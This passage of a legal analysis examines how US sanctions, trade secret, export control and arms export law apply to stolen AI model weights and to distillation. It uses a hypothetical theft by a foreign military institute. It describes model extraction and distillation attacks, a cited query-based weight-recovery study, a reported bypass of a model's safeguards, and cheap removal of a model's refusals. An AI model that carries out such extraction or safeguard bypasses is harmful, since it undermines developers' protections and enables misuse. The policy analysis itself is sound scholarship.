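The exemption limits only IEEPA. It does not make possessing a stolen trade secret lawful, and it does not prevent Congress from passing other laws. After the TikTok rulings, Congress passed a separate statute on the app in 2024, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025.

### Distillation and the law on trade secrets

The six Chinese companies that US agencies named in their September 2026 advisory are accused of distillation, not of copying weights. PAIPA applies only to stolen trade secrets, so the government can use it against these companies only if distillation counts as trade secret theft.

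There are good reasons to think that distillation is usually not theft. A distiller gets the answers that the developer sells to any paying customer, but never the weights. American trade secret law expressly allows reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it). A developer can forbid customers to train other models on its answers, but a customer who does so anyway has normally broken a contract rather than stolen anything.

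However, the law treats misrepresentation as an improper means of getting a secret. Opening thousands of accounts under false names to get round a ban on Chinese customers is therefore different from buying a product and taking it apart. The developer would still have to identify a secret that the answers reveal. Since no single answer is secret, it would have to argue that the model's behaviour as a whole is a secret.

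*Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020) gives this argument some support. Compulife let the public look up life insurance quotes on its website, one at a time. A hacker working for a competitor used a program to collect more than 43 million quotes, which covered every possible customer in two postal areas. The federal appeals court for Florida held that taking so many quotes could be misappropriation of the database behind them, even though the quotes were available to everyone.

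Distillation resembles this in scale and method, but the hacker ended up with a copy of part of Compulife's database, while a distiller gets a new model that behaves somewhat like the old one. A court might see that difference between copying and learning as decisive. Distillation through honest accounts is very unlikely to be theft under existing law, but it is uncertain whether distillation through fraudulent accounts is.

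Computer intrusion law also leaves it unclear whether distillation is illegal, since someone with a working account has permission to query the model. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) concludes that existing laws are "likely not enough" against industrial-scale extraction by state-affiliated actors.

### What the House bill covers

Bills in Congress against distillation include the BLADE Act and the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the second in the House in April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, and the White House issued a memorandum on distillation the next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The committee voted 43 to 0 for an amended version, and the full House vote is listed as pending in *Deterring American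 AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a page on The Lobby, a legislation-tracking site. In June, Huizenga's proposal also went to the House Rules Committee (2026) as an amendment to a larger bill.

As introduced, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the State Department 180 days to identify the foreign entities that have carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models. The department would also have to identify the brokers that sell those entities accounts in breach of a developer's location rules. It would publish a list of the attackers, and a committee of government agencies would vote on adding later offenders to the Entity List, which restricts what they can buy from the United States. The president could also block the property of the attackers and the brokers.

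Despite its title, the bill probably does not cover stolen weights. Its introductory findings include a complaint about foreigners who acquire "model weights" through extraction attacks, but sanctions can apply only to people covered by its definitions. The bill defines an attack as the unauthorised extraction of a model's capabilities to build or improve "another AI model", then sets conditions for "such querying". The definition has not mentioned querying before, which looks like a drafting slip, but the phrase shows that the sponsors had querying in mind. The listed signs of an attack are also all features of queries, such as their number, pattern and timing.

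A thief who copies a weights file sends no queries and ends up with the same model, not another one. The State Department could argue that copying the file is the most complete way to extract a model's capabilities, and that the institute's retrained version is another model, but this would stretch the text. A clause mentioning unauthorised copying of weights would remove the doubt.

The bill would clearly apply to weights in one unusual situation, when someone extracts them through queries, without permission, to improve their own model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final table of weights from two small OpenAI models by sending ordinary queries, for less than $20. Nobody has shown how to recover all of a large model's weights this way.

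The bill's test for distillers is much easier to meet than PAIPA's. It doesn't require a trade secret, a significant theft or a threat to the country. Breaching the developer's terms is enough if they specifically forbid training other models on the outputs.

The bill sets no minimum size, which is a weakness. If a Chinese university built a small chatbot today the way Stanford built Alpaca, against the developer's terms, it would apparently count as an attacker under the bill, as would a company that sent millions of queries through fake accounts. The Center for Data Innovation supports action on distillation but wants Congress to narrow the bill so it does not discourage legitimate research.

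### Arguments over punishing distillers

Supporters of the bill say that distillation undermines other American policies. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed it, argues that Chinese companies use distillation to get round the export controls on AI chips by copying American models instead of training their own. The Center for Data Innovation adds that a distilled model can help a foreign army and may lack the original's safeguards. It also objects that foreign competitors benefit from expensive American research without paying for it.

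The case for sanctions is strongest where companies used fraud. Selling fake accounts is clearly dishonest, and a developer would find it hard to sue the broker in China. The argument that distillation undermines chip export controls is less certain, because a company still needs many chips to train a large model on another model's answers, and more to serve it to customers. Distillation therefore reduces the effect of the controls but does not eliminate it.

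China rejects the accusation. In July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering sanctions, its commerce ministry said that sanctions would have no factual or legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry said that Chinese models appear at almost the same time as American ones and that some are among the best. It added that many American companies also distil Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

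Similar release dates are weak evidence against distillation, because a Chinese developer can distil an older American model while it prepares its own new one. American use of Chinese models is a better argument, since it shows the industry regards distillation as normal, but the model's developer does not always permit it. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that expressly permits distillation, while the leading American developers forbid it for their closed models. The start-ups' concern is more practical. If the government blocked a Chinese developer, they might no longer be able to pay for its hosted models, and the status of its free weights would depend on the Berman Amendment.

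If the bill passed, a hostile operator that claimed it had only distilled a model, rather than stolen its weights, would be admitting to conduct for which the United States could block its property.

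## Weights under export control law: the 2025 weights rule and the 2026 order to Anthropic

Export controls mostly apply to items, whereas sanctions apply to people and companies that a government has singled out. American export controls keep applying after an item leaves the country, whoever holds it, which would suit a stolen weights file that may pass through several hands and countries. From January 2025 to November 2026, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) contained a control written for model weights, but the Commerce Department never enforced it and has now repealed it. The remaining general rules cover stolen weights only in some cases.

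### How the regulations work

The EAR cover goods, software and technology, where "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Items in the United States are subject to the regulations, as are US-origin items anywhere in the world. Some foreign-made items are also covered, such as those with more than a set share of controlled US content and those made with certain US technology or equipment.

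Most of these items need no licence. An exporter looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and shows the countries to which exporting it requires a licence. An item not on the list belongs to a leftover category called EAR99 and can go to most countries without a licence. The exporter must also check who will receive the item and why, because some recipients and uses require a licence whatever the item is.

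The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner. An upload therefore counts, whereas the National Stolen Property Act requires something physical to cross the border. Sending the item from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and passing it to someone else within a foreign country is an in-country transfer. Either can require a licence. In the running example, the regulations could apply both when the thief uploads the weights and when the institute gives the cloud company a copy.

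When a company in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person in the country, the law also treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*. Permanent residents are exempt, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* explains, and so are people with protected status, such as refugees. The rule does not cover object code.

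It is uncertain whether weights are technology or software. They resemble object code because a machine can use them but a person can't read them. If they were object code, an AI company could let foreign staff in the United States handle them without a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats them as technology, because weights and a model's design together make up the entire working model. The classification matters less for a thief who sends the file abroad, since a person can export both software and technology.

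### ECCN 4E091

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. Most of the rule concerned AI chips, but it also created an export control classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced AI models. The "E" marks the entry as technology. The control applied to models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations and excluded open-weight models, according to King & Spalding. That threshold is about 120 times the computation Meta used to train the largest Llama 2 model.

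Exporting such weights to any country required a licence. An exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 close allies, including Japan and Britain, provided they kept the weights out of arms-embargoed countries. Exporters outside the exception could expect their licence applications to be refused.

The rule also covered weights trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* describes a warning sign that the rule gave cloud providers. A provider in the United States had to be careful when it trained an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and then handed over the weights.

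The rule would not have stopped a theft, because a thief would not apply for a licence. It would still have helped prosecutors, because almost any transfer of a frontier model to a company outside the allied countries would have been an offence. They would not have needed to show that the recipient was part of an army, or even that the weights were a trade secret.

### From non-enforcement to repeal

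On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. Many writers have treated this as the end of the rule. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) writes that President Trump rescinded the rule as soon as he returned to office, and the Harvard Law Review dates the rescission to May 2025.

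Both are wrong about the law, though not about what happened in practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates the executive branch for Congress, examined the announcement at a senator's request. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), dated 12 May, found that the AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations. Commerce had told GAO that it had only begun to rescind the rule. GAO also concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress before it took effect.

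The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the 2025 rule on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed the entry for weights. It also removed the provisions on weights trained abroad, the warning sign for cloud providers and the definition of "model weights", according to Gayed's investor newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). The new rule took effect immediately, and BIS is accepting comments until January 2027. BIS is unlikely to restore the control on weights in response to those comments, since it never wanted that control.

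The licence requirement remained in the regulations between May 2025 and November 2026, so a thief who sent frontier weights to an unlisted company in Brazil, for example, during that period may have violated it. But a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation, and a defence lawyer would point out that the government had publicly said it was not enforcing the rule, so prosecutors would do better to charge the theft itself.

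### What still needs a licence

With ECCN 4E091 gone, weights are probably EAR99, unless a particular model fits another entry on the list. Whether an export needs a licence now depends mainly on the recipient:

| Who receives the closed weights | Under the 2025 rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A company headquartered in a close ally | Usually no licence | No licence |
| An ordinary company in most other countries | Licence, normally refused | No licence |
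| A party on the Entity List | Licence | Licence, if the listing covers all items |
| A military-intelligence body in China or Russia | Licence | Licence |

The Entity List restricts exports to named foreign parties, and many of its entries cover every item subject to the EAR. China's National University of Defense Technology has been on it since 2015. The rule on military intelligence also covers any item, but only for intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces in certain countries, so a military institute that does other research may not be covered.

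In the running example, whether the transfer breaks export control law now depends heavily on the institute's exact identity. If the institute is on the Entity List, sending it the weights without a licence is a violation. If it is an unlisted laboratory that designs ships, the same transfer may need no licence, although it is still a crime under trade secret law. Adding the institute to the list afterwards would not make the earlier transfer an export violation.

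### The order of 12 June 2026

Five months before the repeal, Commerce used the EAR differently, to restrict two specific models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to export, reexport or transfer Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, then its newest and most powerful models. The order covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

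Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone.

The letter was an "is informed" letter. BIS uses these to tell a company privately that a particular export now needs a licence, and they take effect without the usual public notice. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

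The dispute began when a US company, reportedly Amazon, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein sets out both sides. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

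Commerce cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was the EAR's military-intelligence rule, which lets BIS require a licence for any item when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach a military-intelligence user in countries such as China and Russia.

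Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that this fear had some factual basis, given reports of the models' hacking abilities. However, the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses Commerce had in mind, and it applied equally to a Norwegian hospital and a Chinese signals unit. Commerce could argue that anyone abroad might pass the models' abilities on, but that argument would justify a worldwide ban on nearly anything useful to a spy, which would defeat the purpose of naming particular countries in the rule.

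On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued in the federal court in Washington. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers and that the models' answers were informational materials. The second argument looks weak because the Berman Amendment limits sanctions under IEEPA, and Commerce had relied on a different statute.

Three days after the lawsuit, Lutnick partly lifted the order with a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Both models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Their return probably left little for a court to remedy in the customer's case, so the court may never rule on whether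 the order was lawful.

### Using a model and receiving its weights

Advisory opinions that BIS issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 give good reason to doubt the order's assumption that letting a foreigner use a model exports the model. In them, BIS said that a customer abroad who uses software on an American server has not received an export if the customer can't download it. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) contrasts this with making software available for download abroad, which BIS does treat as an export.

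The text of the EAR also suggests that letting a foreign person use a model does not release its weights. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, technology is released when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals it, or when the technology itself is exchanged. A person who types a question into Fable gets an answer but learns nothing about the weights that produced it. The House also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

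Commerce's best reply is that if a rival can copy a model's abilities from enough questions and answers, a process called distillation, then access to the model reveals some of what the weights contain. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, which the deemed export rule leaves out even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to source code. It would be odd if the chance of imperfect copying turned access to a model into a release when it does not do so for programs.

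Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, under which particular answers count as exports. If a model explains how to build something that the EAR control, the explanation may be controlled technology, as it would be in an email from an engineer. The theory is plausible for some answers, but it cannot easily justify cutting off a user who wants help with a spreadsheet.

These doubts don't apply to the weights themselves, because someone who sends the file abroad transfers the whole model. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, and Commerce's 2025 rule also covered weights but not hosted access. A court is therefore unlikely to hold that sending weights out of the country is not an export.

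The difference also affects the institute's customers. Under Commerce's June theory, every foreigner who rented the stolen model from the cloud company would be receiving an American item, while under the older view only someone who received the file would be.

### The thief as exporter

A thief who copies the weights to a server abroad exports them, because the definition covers "sending or taking" an item out of the country and does not require the person to own it. The definition should also apply to a hacker abroad who downloads them. Under § 734.15, any act that causes a release of technology "to yourself or another person" needs the same authorisation as an export to that person would. This includes using access information, such as passwords and decryption keys. The provision closely describes a foreign hacker who logs in with a stolen password and downloads the weights.

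Whether the export also violates the EAR depends on the recipient. A thief who uploads the file directly to an institute on the Entity List commits a violation. If the thief first takes it to a flat in Madrid, the violation probably occurs only when they send it on to the institute, because Commerce has repealed the weights rule.

A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, a longer maximum term than for either crime in the Economic Espionage Act. Prosecutors have used similar charges against hackers under the separate rules for military items. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, helped hackers in China choose which files to steal from American defence companies, including files on Boeing's C-17 transport plane. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included exporting military data without a licence, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison.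 Because he pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether stealing data over the internet is an export.

### The developer that was hacked

A developer whose systems were broken into has probably not violated the EAR, because it did not send or take anything out of the country. By contrast, a company that emails a controlled file abroad by mistake can be liable, because it sent the file itself and civil penalties do not require intent.

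The government could argue that bad security was an "act causing the release", but failing to protect a server is hard to describe as an act, and the EAR impose no general duty to protect technology from theft. The argument would be stronger if the developer had left the weights on a server where anyone abroad could download them, because BIS considers making software available for download an export.

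A theft by an employee could also reveal that the developer had already broken export law. If the weights needed a licence for the employee's home country and the developer had none, giving the employee access to the files was an unlawful deemed export. This would have been a serious concern for AI companies if Commerce had enforced the 2025 rule. It now arises only for weights that still need a licence for that person, either because of a control on the model or because the employee works for a restricted organisation.

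### When a leaked file becomes "published"

Information that anyone can get is outside the EAR. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software counts as published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by posting it on a public website. The definition doesn't specify who must do the posting, so a stolen model on BitTorrent seems to count as published.

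The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) shows that officials knew about this problem. A commenter on the draft warned that it did not appear to cover information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed, noted that other laws and regulations deal with such cases, and left the definition unchanged.

A defendant would read this reply as a decision that stolen files are no longer subject to the EAR and are left to trade secret law and criminal law. The government could argue that the reply leaves the question open, and that further dissemination of a stolen file is restricted because passing on a trade secret is unlawful. BIS said that copyright and ordinary property rights in the physical medium do not count as restrictions on dissemination, but it did not mention trade secrets. The defendant's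 reading is closer to the text, but no court seems to have ruled on the question.

If the defendant is right, a thief who sends the weights privately to one listed institute violates the EAR, but may avoid a violation by posting them where anyone, including the institute, can get them. Posting may also release the file from the EAR sooner than it ends trade secret protection, which in California depends on whether the people who could profit from the secret have learned it. Another commenter on the draft called internet posting a "loophole" because the site might be obscure and the posting brief, but BIS kept it.

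A file that circulates only among invited members of a private site is probably not published, since the public can't get it. It is less clear whether a file is published when a thief sells copies to any buyer, because the examples of published information include subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy them.

BIS can keep control of a file after publication. The same section keeps certain encryption software and files for making guns under the EAR even after someone has posted them online, but it contains no such exception for model weights. The 2025 rule would not have solved this problem either, because it excluded open-weight models, and a leaked model is hard to distinguish from an open-weight one.

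The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have used the exclusion in June, since so many people already had access to Fable. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic had offered Fable as a service without publishing its weights.

### General Prohibition 10

The last of the EAR's ten general prohibitions comes closest to a rule against handling stolen goods. It bars anyone from selling, buying, financing, storing, using or servicing an item subject to the EAR if they know that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it. Knowledge includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, and a court can infer that awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts.

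On the day in May 2025 that it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS also showed how broadly it reads General Prohibition 10. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists guidance on advanced Chinese chips among the documents BIS released. The guidance named three Ascend chips, the 910B, 910C and 910D, designed by Huawei, which is on the Entity List. BIS presumed that the chips' makers had used American software or equipment without the necessary licence. Anyone who used the chips without permission therefore risked violating the prohibition, even a company in a third country that had bought them openly.

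The case against a company that hosts stolen weights is in one respect easier than a case over a chip made in China. BIS can claim authority over the chip only through the American tools used to make it, whereas the weights are American from the start because the developer trained them in the United States. The prohibition also covers storing and using an item, and the cloud company does both.

The other steps are harder. BIS must show that a violation occurred. For the chips, it could point to Huawei's place on the Entity List. For the weights, it must show an unlicensed transfer to the institute or to another recipient for whom a licence was required. If the institute is not on the list and does no intelligence work, there may be no violation for the cloud company to know about. BIS must also prove that the company knew. The Huawei guidance gave the whole industry notice of which products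 to avoid, but there is no public notice of a stolen model until the developer or the government issues one. A letter from BIS could give the company notice.

The cloud company could also argue that the institute's retraining turned the model into a foreign item. That argument is unconvincing if the institute only removed the refusals, which costs very little. It would be more serious if the institute had spent months training the model further, but the EAR have no test for how much training would be enough.

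If the institute posts the weights online and they count as published, they are no longer subject to the EAR, and the prohibition applies only to items that are. Publishing the weights might therefore protect the institute's host from export charges, although sanctions under PAIPA could still apply.

General Prohibition 10 might even reach customers who knowingly send questions to a stolen model, since they are using it in the ordinary sense of the word. On BIS's older view, a customer who rents a model doesn't receive an export, but the prohibition is not limited to exports. BIS has not said that the prohibition covers customers of stolen models, and that would be an ambitious reading.

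Foreign governments may not accept any of this. The US Commerce Department first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated American law, then softened the wording after China protested. China's commerce ministry warned that companies that helped carry out the American measures might violate Chinese law. In an earlier case, a Dutch court in 1982 ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union, despite a US export ban. Courts in a third country probably could not make a local cloud company obey General Prohibition 10, but the United States can still cut off the company's supply of American chips.

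### The chips that run the copy

The rule that repealed the weights control also created a control that might apply to the cloud company without any proof of theft. The new control requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre, in any country, if the supplier knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing to or for an entity headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The same applies if a data centre that already has the chips later starts providing such computing. Data centres that were doing so before the rule took effect have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

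If the institute is in China and the cloud company runs the stolen model on American chips, the company is arguably providing computing for the institute, even when the customers come from elsewhere. BIS would not have to show where the weights came from, whether they were still secret or whether the institute had retrained them.

The rule's main limit is its threshold, which Morrison Foerster gives as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, scores nearly 16,000, so the rule applies from around 760 of them. Renting the model to thousands of customers could require that many chips. An eight-chip server running one copy for the institute's own staff is far below the threshold.

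## Treating files as weapons: encryption code and 3D-printed guns

Civilian export rules now place few limits on weights and may stop applying once a thief posts the file online. Arms export rules are stricter. The State Department keeps the US Munitions List, a catalogue of military items, and enforces it through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The list covers software and technical information as well as hardware. The government has used it against files that ordinary people could download, first encryption programs in the 1990s and later the plans for a plastic pistol.

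### Encryption on the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It was mainly a military and diplomatic tool when the United States put it on the munitions list in 1954. By the 1990s banks, software companies and private individuals wanted it too, but sending a program with strong encryption abroad still required an arms export licence.

The government did allow exports of weak encryption, usually with keys 40 bits long. There are about 1.1 trillion such keys, and in 1995 a French researcher with some 120 computers took eight days to find the one that unlocked a message from Netscape's web browser. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so this kind of search could not feasibly find the 128-bit keys in Netscape's American version, and foreign customers knew that the product they were getting was worse.

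Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. Somebody posted it online and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators looked into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence for three years, and in January 1996 prosecutors closed the case without charging him. By then people all over the world were using PGP. MIT Press had also printed the source code as a book, which anyone could legally take abroad and scan, but AI model weights are far too long to export this way.

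Two academics went to court for the right to publish encryption code. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the federal appeals court for California held that encryption source code was expression, because cryptographers used it to state and test their ideas. It gave no view on object code. The court later withdrew its decision so that it could rehear the case, but never reheard it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the federal appeals court for Ohio went further and held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects all source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

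President Clinton had already moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the civilian export rules in November 1996, leaving only products designed for military use on the list. His order said the government controlled encryption software because of what it did, not the information it contained. Exports of the code were still restricted, and both academics ended up challenging the Commerce Department's controls. In January 2000, Commerce began letting people post source code online if they notified the government.

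### The Liberator pistol

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company run by Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol that a 3D printer can make almost entirely from plastic. Within days the State Department told the company to remove them while officials decided whether the files were technical data under the ITAR. The company complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies were on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site.

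Defense Distributed sued in 2015. The next year the federal appeals court for Texas refused to let it repost the files while the case continued. The majority based its decision on a comparison of harms and declined to decide the free speech question, so Popular Science's *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren’t Free Speech, Court Rules* gives the wrong impression. Waiting would cause the company some delay if it eventually won, but files posted under a temporary order would stay online even if the government won. The same reasoning would apply to a dispute over publishing weights.

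*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a post on a Richmond law journal's site, notes that the Trump administration settled in June 2018, before any court had resolved the free speech claim. The government agreed to let the company publish the files and to pay nearly $40,000 towards its costs. The files went back online in late July, but within days a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement at the request of several states. The company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores, say in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that "millions of downloads" followed its publications in 2012–2013 and 2018. This is the company's own figure and includes other gun files, but even the 100,000 downloads in 2013 were far too many to recall.

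In 2020 the State Department transferred control of most non-automatic firearms to Commerce, though litigation delayed the part about printable files until 2021. eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* (2026) still includes fully automatic guns. The transfer created Commerce's exception for published gun files that are ready to load into a printer.

In 2018 New Jersey also made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who are not licensed gun manufacturers. Defense Distributed now screens its visitors and refuses unlicensed New Jersey residents and anyone outside the United States. The law therefore changed how a company with a known address behaved, but it could not remove the copies already in circulation.

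### Whether weights are speech

The company challenged New Jersey's law and lost in the federal appeals court in Philadelphia in February 2026. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for a unanimous panel that the First Amendment covers code when someone uses it to express ideas, but not when the code is purely functional. To tell the difference, judges should consider the kind of code, its purpose, how people use it, what it communicates, and who is communicating with whom. The company had not explained what its files did, so the court did not decide whether they were speech.

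Krause rejected the comparison with musical scores because a score cannot carry out a task merely by being written. She also noted that laws against distributing viruses or ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) nevertheless argues that the ruling improved tech companies' chances of protecting their code, because the court accepted that some code is speech.

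Blackman and Flores have asked the Supreme Court to follow *Junger* instead. Under that approach, communicative code counts as speech, and judges consider its function only when deciding how far the government may regulate it. The Supreme Court's docket in *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) shows that New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November and lists no decision yet on whether to hear the case.

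The argument over weights began before this ruling. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, asked the public about open-weight models. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* quotes the Abundance Institute, a think tank, which argued that weights "communicate information to a computer" as object code does, and that publishing them is protected. The comparison to object code may hurt the institute's case, because in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) the federal appeals court in New York held that giving instructions to a computer is never protected speech, although it protected code that one programmer shares with another.

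*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study by two AI safety researchers, concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. That seems right for a file whose only use is to run the model. But researchers also study weights to learn how models work, so a developer that published its weights for this purpose would have a better claim to protection. The study itself treats restrictions on releasing open models as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow.

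A thief who sends weights to a military institute expresses nothing, but a stranger who republishes the stolen file might rely on *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). In that case, the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast a phone call that others had illegally intercepted. However, the call was about a teachers' pay dispute, which was a matter of public interest. In 2003 California's Supreme Court held that free speech protections did not prevent a judge from ordering a website owner to stop posting DVD encryption secrets, partly because the technical details were not a matter of public debate.

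### What a munitions listing would add

The State Department can add an item to the U.S. Munitions List if it gives a critical military or intelligence advantage. The Arms Export Control Act bars courts from reviewing that decision, though a constitutional challenge may still be possible. The table compares the rules for closed weights that have no specific civilian export control with the rules that would apply if the department listed them.

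| | Civilian rules now | If weights were on the munitions list |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company in China | Usually no licence | Licence, normally refused under the US arms embargo |
| Ordinary company in Brazil | No licence | Licence |
| Registration | None | Makers and exporters register every year, from $3,000 |
| Foreign product containing the weights | Often free of US control | Controlled, however small the US share |
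| File posted without permission | Probably no longer controlled | Still controlled, in the State Department's view |
| Maximum civil penalty in 2025 | About $374,000, or twice the value of the deal | About $1.27 million, or twice the value of the deal |
| Maximum criminal penalty | 20 years and $1 million | The same |

In the running example, prosecutors would no longer need to show that the institute was on a restricted list, because the thief's first upload abroad would violate the ITAR whoever received it. Americans would also need permission to provide "defense services", which include helping foreigners use or modify a listed item. An American engineer who helped the institute retrain the model could therefore commit a crime even without sending it any files.

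The ITAR and the civilian export rules differ most in how they treat leaks. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that the ITAR, unlike the civilian rules, exempt information from control only if it is released through particular channels, such as bookshops, libraries and university research. The State Department holds that people need its approval before they put controlled data in the public domain, so a thief could not remove the weights from control by posting them.

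The text of the ITAR is less clear than the State Department's position. In 2015 the department proposed to state explicitly that an unauthorised release does not put data in the public domain, and to ban people from passing on data they knew had been released without permission. It left both changes out of its final rules the next year, so a person who merely shared a link to leaked weights could still argue that the weights were in the public domain.

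### A holder abroad

The ITAR legally apply to a listed item anywhere in the world. The institute would need American permission to give the cloud company a copy, and the company would need permission to pass the file on. But the regulations do not require a foreign holder to delete anything, and the United States would still have to arrest the people responsible. In the PGP and Liberator cases, the government pursued the publisher at home but not the foreign downloaders.

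Listing the weights under the ITAR could even weaken the case against the cloud company. General Prohibition 10, the ban in the civilian export rules on knowingly handling illegally exported items, does not apply to items under the ITAR. The ITAR have no clear counterpart and mainly cover exports, transfers, brokering and unauthorised changes of use. If the cloud company only received its copy and kept running it, prosecutors would probably have to charge it with helping in the transfer.

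The listing would also not control the stolen model's output. Just Security reports an experiment in which the Law Reform Institute, working with an arms export expert, asked models from four leading American developers about several kinds of military equipment. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to bypass the safeguards, yet every model produced information that the ITAR probably control in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check the answers. An American company that runs the model is probably the exporter of such answers, but there is no American exporter to regulate when a foreign institute runs a stolen copy on its own machines.

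### Nuclear data and the Progressive case

American law on nuclear weapons is stricter still. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "Restricted Data" includes all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this data "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it is created, even by someone who has never worked for the government. The Act punishes people who disclose the data, whether they hold it "lawfully or unlawfully". The maximum penalty is life in prison if they intend to harm the United States or help a foreign country.

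In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had no access to secrets and had worked out the design from published sources, interviews and factory tours. Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, blocked the article, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly preventing it would only restrict the magazine's speech.

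The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a Madison newspaper published a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same information. The government then dropped its case, and *The Progressive* printed the article that November. No higher court has decided whether the government can constitutionally restrict data that private citizens work out for themselves.

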